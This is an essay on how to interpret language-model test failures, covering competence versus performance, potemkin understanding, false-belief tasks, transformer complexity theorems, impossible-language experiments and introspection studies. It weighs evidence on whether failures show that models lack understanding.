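The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know about their language. Performance is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion, when limited memory, distraction and slips also affect the result. English speakers easily understand "the stone the student dropped fell". The rule that allows this sentence also allows "the stone the student the teacher taught dropped fell", which most people can't follow when they first hear it. They can usually work it out with pen and paper, which add to their memory but not to their knowledge of grammar, so they seem to have known the rule all along.

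Success can also occur without competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that machines have knowledge in the human sense. But almost any failure could be blamed on conditions that weren't ideal, since even a hopeless student would pass with the answers in hand. Blaming the conditions is fair only if someone can remove the supposed obstacle without supplying the ability being tested.

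In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently label patterns that look like noise to people, which seems to show that the networks don't see anything the way people do. Part of this apparent difference comes from the rules of the task, because a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person is free to say "noise". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen, most did better than chance.

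### How much a failure should count

The likelihood ratio applies to failures as it does to successes. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and the system then fails a test.

| Test | Systems with the ability that fail | Systems without it that fail | Odds of lacking it after a failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing wording, little time | 40% | 90% | 90 to 40 | 69% |
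| Clear wording, enough time | 5% | 90% | 90 to 5 | 95% |

The systems without the ability do equally badly on both tests, so the second failure is stronger evidence that the ability is missing only because a system with it would rarely fail that test. On the confusing test, a pass would be stronger evidence than a failure. It would put the odds that the system has the ability at 60 to 10, a probability of 86%.

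People who dismiss a model after one mistake are in effect assuming that a model that understood the subject would almost never make that mistake. Teachers have a fair idea of how often a student who understands a subject will still get a question wrong. For a model, the rate depends on what is difficult for the model, which may be something people hardly notice.

### How a test can hide an ability

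Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply Chomsky's distinction to models in only one direction, looking for hidden reasons why a model succeeded but taking its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight and count it as an anthropocentric bias, a tendency to hold models to human standards without good reason.

One of their examples comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who tested whether models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". One can show a model both sentences and ask it to reply "1" or "2", or compare the probabilities it gives to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model could track grammar and still fail the question, because the question also required it to judge the sentences explicitly and report its judgement as a number.

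A model may also have too little computation to show what it can do. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses. In one problem, the model had to identify what was too big when someone put glow sticks in jars and then had to buy larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing but "glow sticks" after more. Its weights had not changed, so the early mistake came from stopping too soon. A third obstacle is interference from another process. For example, memorised answers hid the general method that a small network had already learned for modular addition.

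Comparing models with people is unfair if they take the test under different conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, like the one about the stone. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

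It can be hard to tell whether an obstacle is separate from the ability being tested. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell then tried the same puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly, and reported that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code. This is the right kind of reply because it removes the obstacle and checks the result. Still, people also have to keep their place in the alphabet, and someone who considers tracking an unfamiliar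 order part of reasoning by analogy will not accept that the code only removed an obstacle.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is the habit of dismissing a model's method, even when it succeeds, because people use a different one. They say a model that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition even if no schoolchild adds that way, but a model that looks up memorised sums is not, because it can't deal with new ones. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is, which seems a better standard than its likeness to human thought.

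The same models' scores can overstate what they have grasped when a puzzle is presented in one format and understate it in another. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version and asked for the rule as well as the grid. When models read the grids as text and produced the right answer, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so their scores overstated how often they had found it. When the models saw the grids as images, their scores fell sharply and understated what they had grasped, because in a substantial share of cases they stated the intended rule but failed to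 apply it.

### Concepts that models can define but not use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that an exam can be a good test for people but a bad one for models. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

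To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which *f*\* is the only human interpretation that gets every answer right. Suppose people had only three interpretations of a haiku: the correct one, a 5-8-5 poem, and any three-line poem. Then one 5-8-5 poem would be a keystone, because only someone with the correct interpretation would reject it. But a model might have an interpretation that no person has, such as one that rejects every poem about snow. If the test poem was about snow, the model would pass without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

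They used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models (Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined.

| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
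|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an example that also meets set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the rate for classifying so that guessing would score 1, which makes the rate look higher than it is. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

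Mancoridis and colleagues also asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, and later asked the same models to classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. The researchers take these contradictions as a sign that a model has conflicting ideas of the same concept. That inference seems hasty for some mistakes, since a pianist who plays a wrong note and winces doesn't have two conflicting ideas of the tune.

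In a more general test, models answered exam questions, wrote related questions, wrote right and subtly wrong answers to them, and then graded those answers. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its own errors. But a disagreement would not show that a model had misunderstood the concept if it arose because the model wrote an ambiguous question or failed to put an error into an answer as instructed, and either could happen.

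### Can people use the concepts they define?

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, but they offer examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make.

Research on education suggests that the claim is often false. The physicist Eric Mazur found that many Harvard students who could recite Newton's third law still said that a heavy truck hitting a small car exerts more force on the car than the car exerts on the truck. Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus reported in 1989 that many students who gave the textbook definition of a mathematical function ignored it when deciding whether particular examples were functions. So a definition by itself is not a keystone for people either, and a teacher who heard the physics student define acceleration would still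 set problems to check the student's understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They checked whether models that had also classified several examples correctly then answered ten more questions about the concept correctly, and found only modest improvement. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A system that gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

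Some of the tasks also tested much more than the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. One task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and, in some cases, no repeated numbers. Many people who understand the concept would need several attempts to get this right. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but misclassified only 18% of the examples, so the extra constraints probably explain some of its failures.

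In the psychology tasks, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias, and the right answer was whatever most of three psychologists had said. The models were wrong between 31% and 41% of the time. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, show why such figures need a human comparison. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests of social and moral judgement and similar skills, and the people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. In one test, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially unsupportive, but people on average rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. An error rate of about 30% on subjective questions can therefore be quite ordinary, but these questions were different from those in the potemkin study, so we can't conclude that the models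 did as well as people would have.

*PotARCin* (2026) extends the idea to ARC puzzles. It tests each rule in five ways, while the standard test requires only the new grid. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time, even if switching between kinds of question does not hurt its performance. To correct for this, the researchers also ask the same number of questions of a single kind and compare the results. Only an additional drop when the kinds are mixed would suggest that the model grasps a rule in one way and not in another.

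The seven models in the original experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. But the gap may not have closed. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says that chatbots can write a beautiful, coherent short story and then often fail "in weird ways" when asked about it. The potemkin study gives good reason not to assume that a model can use a concept because it can define it. It gives much weaker support for the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no human would, because nobody measured how humans do on the same tasks.

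### The transparent container

A test from child psychology has caused a longer dispute. A child sees a container whose label doesn't match its contents, and is asked what another child who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. To answer correctly, the child must recognise that someone else can have a false belief. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind.

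Michal Kosinski adapted the test for language models. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. Asked what she loves eating, a model should answer "jam". GPT-4 solved 90% of such tasks. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the container transparent, so that Anna could see the ice cream, but GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95%. Ullman concluded that models probably don't have theory of mind. Others took the failure as a sign that models rely on superficial similarity to familiar stories.

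A model that always repeated the label would pass the original test and fail Ullman's version. Kosinski's published study (2024) guarded against this strategy by including similar stories in which nobody was misled. GPT-4 had to answer eight versions of a story correctly to get credit for a task, but still solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Its mistakes about transparent containers therefore needed a more specific explanation than always repeating the label.

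In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) changed a few words of a story at a time, each time spelling out one step that a reader has to infer. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers from each model to each version. Guessing between the two foods would be right 50% of the time.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
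| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside" | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Keller and Eisenmann attribute the errors to models never having seen a transparent bag, which makes it harder for them to infer that it reveals its contents. The figures don't support this, because explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. GPT-4 did better when told that Anna recognised the contents. Saying that she recognised the label helped very little, though the sentence was almost identical in length and wording, so the improvement did not come merely from adding a sentence or mentioning Anna's mind.

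Pi and colleagues conclude that models go beyond matching patterns but lack robust, human-like theory of mind. They describe the missing step, from looking to recognising, as a common-sense inference. One could equally call it part of theory of mind, since working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of understanding them. Either way, the experiment identified a specific weakness. GPT-4 could work out what Anna loved eating once the story said what she had recognised, but it usually failed to infer that she would recognise it. GPT-3.5 stayed near chance even with this help, so it must have had other difficulties.

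Both models are several generations old, so their errors are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Asking a current model about Anna would not settle much either, because people have discussed Ullman's examples online for more than three years and the model may have learned the answers. Researchers would need to write new alterations and change them one step at a time, as Pi and colleagues did.

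### Puzzles with too many moves

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles got harder. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models had to write out every move.

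Alex Lawsen and other critics replied that the longest solutions would exceed the length limit on the models' answers, and that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution. In these cases, the researchers took failures caused by the task as evidence of limits in the models.

The critics did not explain every failure. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was close to zero at about 10 discs, even though the full list of moves would have fitted within the output limit. One model also failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence that a model can reason through an unfamiliar puzzle.

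### When a failure is good evidence

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a board of experts accepted in 1904 that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was watching people's faces for a sign of when to stop. He predicted that Hans would fail whenever the horse couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst tried both conditions, and Hans failed. Even a few of these failures were strong evidence for Pfungst's explanation, because a horse that read faces was almost certain to fail these tests and a horse that could do arithmetic had no reason to.

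The other ways to make a failure informative all concern how often a system that has the ability would still fail. Removing demands unrelated to the ability being tested lowers that rate, as when Hu and Frank compared probabilities instead of asking for a verdict. Giving people and models the same instructions and examples keeps the rate from being higher for one group than for the other. Testing people who clearly have the ability gives an estimate of the rate, but a task that is easy for people may still contain an obstacle for a model, so it helps to change one thing at a time even after people have passed.

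Claims about hidden competence also need testing. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all of them reached for the helper afterward. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only when it was helped. When they varied the bouncing, the babies preferred whichever character was paired with it. One of the original researchers reasonably replied that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. But in 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no preference for the helper.

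### What strange mistakes reveal

Mitchell thinks the errors of current models still reveal something general about them. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell points out that a person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, while models succeed and fail unpredictably on problems that look alike to people. Mitchell infers that if these systems have internal models of the world, those models are not like ours.

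One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one.

This mistake is not obviously inhuman. In 1980 French researchers reported telling 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asking how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an age from the numbers. Like the models, they seem to have assumed that every number in a school problem is there to be used. An adult mathematician would not do this, but some of the models that did could solve very hard problems. Those models are unusual for combining the mistake with that ability, rather than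 for the mistake itself.

The ARC puzzles give Mitchell better evidence because people did them too. Even when the models answered correctly, their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did and tended to be less abstract. This supports the claim that models reason differently, but a different method can still be good, and judging it requires finding out where it fails. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that understanding may have many dimensions and that a system can have it along some and not others. On this view, failure on a well-designed test shows a gap in one system's understanding, as it did for GPT-4 in Pi and colleagues' work, but it can't show that no system of the same design could ever fill that gap.

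## When can an argument from architecture show that a system cannot understand?

Critics of language models often conclude from a failure that no system of the same design could ever understand. Written out in steps, the argument usually goes like this:

1. This model failed a test of understanding.
2. The failure shows that the model doesn't understand.
3. The model doesn't understand because of its architecture.
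4. So no system with this architecture can understand.

Step 1 needs a fair test, and step 2 needs a reason to think that the model lacks the competence and didn't just perform badly. Step 3 is the claim that the architecture caused the failure. An architecture is a fixed design whose weights are set by training, so the failure may instead come from the weights, the size of the network, the training data or the prompt. To show that the architecture is the cause, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. For example, it would have been wrong to blame the modular addition network's architecture for the mistakes it made early in training.

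Even if step 3 is true, step 4 doesn't follow. Step 3 is about one trained model at one time, while step 4 covers every possible set of weights, every size, every kind of training and every way of using the model, including models that nobody has built. If each of 100 billion weights could take only two values, there would still be 2^100,000,000,000 different networks of that design, and the test covered only one of them. People also tend to widen the class of systems as they argue, from one chatbot to all transformers, then to all language models, then to all machines.

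Something else has to justify such a large step. It could be a theorem that holds for all weights, a pattern of failures across many models, or a premise about what understanding requires that excludes the whole class.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Almost all language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer computes new activations for every token, using the activations of other tokens in the layer below. A layer processes all the tokens at the same time, which makes training fast. But the number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of sequential steps to produce each token, however long the question is.

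*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks how many of its inputs are 1. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The paper proved that threshold circuits of constant depth, which may get wider but not deeper as the input gets longer, can compute anything that a transformer computes in one pass. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve.

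Tracking a ball hidden under one of five shuffled cups is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. If the ball starts under cup 1 and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, the ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier swaps left the ball, and most experts believe that no constant-depth circuit can find the ball for lists of swaps of every length.

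The theorem assumes, among other things, that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, which is fairly realistic. Nobody has proved that the cup game lies outside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

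The limit also concerns perfect answers on arbitrarily long inputs. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps. If each round took four layers, a 60-layer network could in principle handle 32,768 swaps in one pass.

Most importantly, the theorem does not cover a model that uses its own output, as language models do whenever they write more than one token. Merrill and Sabharwal say this themselves, and in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) they worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps before it answers. The last row comes from results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

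| Written steps for an input of length *n* | If *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | 1,000 | The cup game, and anything else that needs only a fixed number of states |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

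Written steps help because each new token goes back through the whole network. In the cup game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so it only has to combine the last position with the next swap. To imitate a computer, the model records what the computer writes in its memory at each step and which way it moves along that memory. When the computer has to read something, the model adds up the past moves to find the computer's current location, looks for the last time the computer was there, and retrieves what it wrote.

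*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that with *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of size *T* can. Extra workspace doesn't have the same effect as extra steps. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), adding blank tokens as workspace keeps a transformer within TC⁰, while running its layers repeatedly gives it more depth.

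Tools have a similar effect to written steps. If a model writes a short program and a computer runs it, the program can repeat a step as often as the problem requires. The model still deserves some credit for the answer because it had to write a suitable program, just as a student who uses a calculator has to know what to calculate.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, so they don't show that any actual model understands anything. They do show that a transformer can do more than the limit on a single pass allows.

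### Brains have limits too

The theorem supports a claim about understanding only with a further premise, such as "anyone who understands a task can do it at any length, in one go and without notes". People don't meet this standard. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people make complex judgements in a few hundred, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Nobody can glance at a list of 10,000 cup swaps and say where the ball is, but people who can follow the list with a finger and a pencil clearly understand the game. A student with a pencil should be compared with a model that is allowed to write.

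Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a different limit for transformers in which the numbers that encode a token's position stay within a fixed range, a class they say includes most modern language models. If someone changes a small enough fraction of a long prompt but keeps the last token the same, the probabilities for the next token can barely change.

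Suppose such a network has learned to continue a row of zeros with another zero, and that changing up to 1% of the tokens doesn't change this prediction. If a sequence repeats 199 zeros followed by a 1, only 0.5% of its tokens differ from a row of zeros, so the network will predict 0 even when a 1 is due. Whatever the threshold, some repeating pattern differs from a row of zeros by less, so no single transformer of this kind can learn every repeating pattern. But for any finite list of repeating patterns, some transformer can learn them all.

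Pasten and colleagues also gave language models a row of 190 zeros and versions with a few random changes. Changing one symbol never altered any model's next token. This fits the theorem, but 0 is a sensible guess after a row of almost all zeros, so the output isn't really a mistake. People who merely look along a row of 199 zeros and a single 1 will also miss the 1. They can count the symbols instead, but a model can also use a program that reads the sequence and counts them.

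Both theorems help predict failures. If a model answers a very long sequential problem immediately, we have reason to suspect a guess, a memorised answer or a shortcut. But neither theorem shows that people who understand can do something that transformers, used in the ordinary way, can't.

### Languages that no human could learn

In a 2023 essay for *The New York Times*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a testable claim about architecture. They argued that language models can't distinguish languages that humans could learn from languages that humans couldn't. In Chomsky's view, the human mind comes prepared for rules based on the structure of phrases, but not for rules based on counting, such as "put the negation three words after the verb". A system that picks up any pattern in its data should learn both kinds of rule equally well, and so would not acquire language as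 people do.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on "impossible" languages made by altering it. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely options would leave a model as uncertain about the next token as it is. The models had higher perplexity on the impossible languages, which seemed to refute Chomsky.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this conclusion. In one of Kallini's comparisons, a verb ending was right next to its verb in the possible language and several words later in the impossible one. Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the impossible rule therefore introduced both counting and distance. Distance alone could explain the difficulty, and human languages often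 link distant words. The same year, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 usually learned real languages more easily than impossible ones, but had lower perplexity on an impossible version of Italian than on real Italian.

The newest experiments also conflict. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2 with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. GPT-2 learned English more easily than English with every sentence reversed, and its error score was up to 2.25 times as high on the reversed version. The LSTMs did about equally well on both. This comparison suits step 3 of the argument because the two architectures had the same training text. But Wang and Ma trained each network only once per language, so some differences may be due to chance.

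Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, side with Chomsky. They trained models of different sizes on altered English and calculated how much higher the perplexity was than for ordinary English:

| Change to English | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse part of each sentence | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Put the verb marker four words later | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
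| Shuffle words by a fixed rule | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Shuffle words at random | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |

The largest model learned the moved verb marker almost as easily as English but had some difficulty with the fixed shuffle. Random shuffling remained hard for every model, as one would expect, because it destroys information and leaves no rule to learn. Even GPT-2 had little difficulty (+1.1%) when Jia and colleagues reversed whole sentences, the hardest change in Wang and Ma's experiment.

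Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens before they saw any altered English, so they may have learned to translate it into a language they knew. With practice, English speakers can also learn to read sentences backwards. Chomsky's claim is about what a learner can acquire from scratch, and testing it at this scale would require training a large model on an impossible language from the start.

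Leivada and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that eight models gave to sentences revealed which ones were ungrammatical. They compared "a glass of cold water" with the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold", the strange "a glass of cold tears" and the nonsensical "a glass of cold laptops". The models gave nonsensical sentences even lower probabilities than ungrammatical ones, and gave strange sentences about the same probabilities as ungrammatical ones. A low probability therefore doesn't show that a model has detected a grammatical error. This weakens attempts to use probabilities to prove that models know grammar, but it doesn't show that models lack that knowledge, because one probability can reflect several kinds of knowledge at once.

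These results do not support a claim about all transformers, because how well a transformer learns an impossible language seems to depend on its size, its previous training and the language itself. Even if Chomsky is right, it would mainly follow that language models are poor theories of how children learn to talk. Concluding that they don't understand English requires the further premise that anyone who can learn an impossible language cannot understand a possible one. That is hard to believe, since a woman who taught herself to speak backwards would understand English as well as before.

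### From 3% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

Generalisations from failures can quickly become outdated. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, as François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

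Training and the test setup changed between the two results, so they don't show what caused the improvement. But the conclusion that language models can't solve such puzzles fails whether or not the architecture also changed. If the architecture stayed much the same, it wasn't what made o3 fail. If it changed in some important way, o3's failure didn't show that language models with a different design would fail too.

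The higher score doesn't prove understanding, because models have solved simpler puzzles of this type using rules that the puzzles' designers didn't intend. A critic in 2025 may also have had good reasons to say that o3 lacked an ability, but would have been wrong to treat a low score as evidence about models that didn't exist yet. A pattern of failures supports a broader claim better if it persists as models get larger, train on different data and have more time to answer, and if someone can explain why it should continue.

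### The octopus and the ambiguity barrier

Some arguments don't depend on test scores. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

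Small talk goes well. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it works for the other person. The octopus can only send vague encouragement, because it doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as a coconut or what a speaker intends. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language, the words themselves, has no way to learn meaning. In their example, an octopus that has learned English only by intercepting two people's messages can't tell one of them how to fend off a bear with sticks. As a prediction about behaviour, this depends on how little the octopus has read. Language models have trained on a great many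 descriptions of ropes, bears and sticks, and current ones can give sensible advice about all three. But good advice doesn't refute the argument from the definition, which implies that a system that has never been in contact with bears doesn't mean bears by "bear", however well it answers.

So the argument depends on the definition of meaning rather than on architecture. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training linked words to other things, such as images. Their argument would not apply to the same transformer trained in this way.

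In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) offers what he calls a semi-formal proof that language models can't understand. He describes a language as a mapping between a set of concepts and a set of words. People learn the concepts, the words and the mapping, while a language model learns only how likely each word is to follow others. Nissani then imagines two communities, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, they use the same words with the same probabilities. A model trained on these probabilities cannot distinguish whether a word refers to the human concept or the ant concept, a limit Nissani calls an ambiguity barrier.

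The proof assumes much of what it is meant to show. Nissani states without argument that language models don't learn concepts. As evidence that people do have them, he cites neurons that respond selectively to a particular concept, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, across several kinds of input. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet behaves similarly. Anyone who accepts the neurons as evidence of concepts needs a reason to reject the feature as evidence.

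Even if Nissani is right that the same texts could describe two different worlds, the ambiguity is smaller than he thinks. Suppose the texts say that something called a "stone" falls 5 metres in one second, 20 in two and 44 in three. If ants write the same texts truthfully about something else, that thing must follow the same pattern. A model could therefore grasp that the distance grows with the square of the time without being able to tell which world the texts describe or what "stone" refers to. If understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are related, a model could have much of it on either side of the barrier.

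Nissani's proof also doesn't address the view that a model's words are connected to stones through the people who wrote its training text. On that view, the model's history determines what its words refer to, as it does for a student who has only read about Waterloo.

### Does introspection need a lasting subject?

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that current language models can't introspect because there is no subject to do it. Introspection takes time, so the subject who has a mental state must still exist when reporting it. A person persists through a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions in which earlier states cause later ones. A chatbot appears to persist through a conversation, but each reply is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only a written record links the replies. Zakharova compares the chatbot's "I" to the "I" in a fictional character's diary.

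Zakharova also gives an argument for people who think that a momentary subject could introspect. If I notice that I am hungry, I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. But a model that judges its own state from text could judge any other system's state in the same way, so it can be wrong about whose state it is.

Her target is an experiment in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* by Comșa and Shanahan (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a program picks less likely tokens. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high one, it wrote about "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa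 and Shanahan call this a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature caused the sentence's style and the style led to a correct report. Their examples were only illustrations, and they say the model's judgement wasn't always right.

Zakharova objects that a person could read an old paragraph of their own and infer from its jumbled style that they had been anxious. That isn't introspection, and the same inference would work equally well on someone else's paragraph. She suggests testing whether models judge their own temperature better than they judge other models'.

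Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, ran such a test on four models from OpenAI and Google. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and those asked to write a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation.

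This standard is good, and the models clearly failed it here. But temperature is an odd thing to introspect on, because it affects how a program chooses among probabilities the network has already computed. Asking a model to sense it is a bit like asking people to sense their blood group. The result shows little about states inside the network that the text did not reveal, such as Gemma's stored confidence or the concepts that Lindsey injected.

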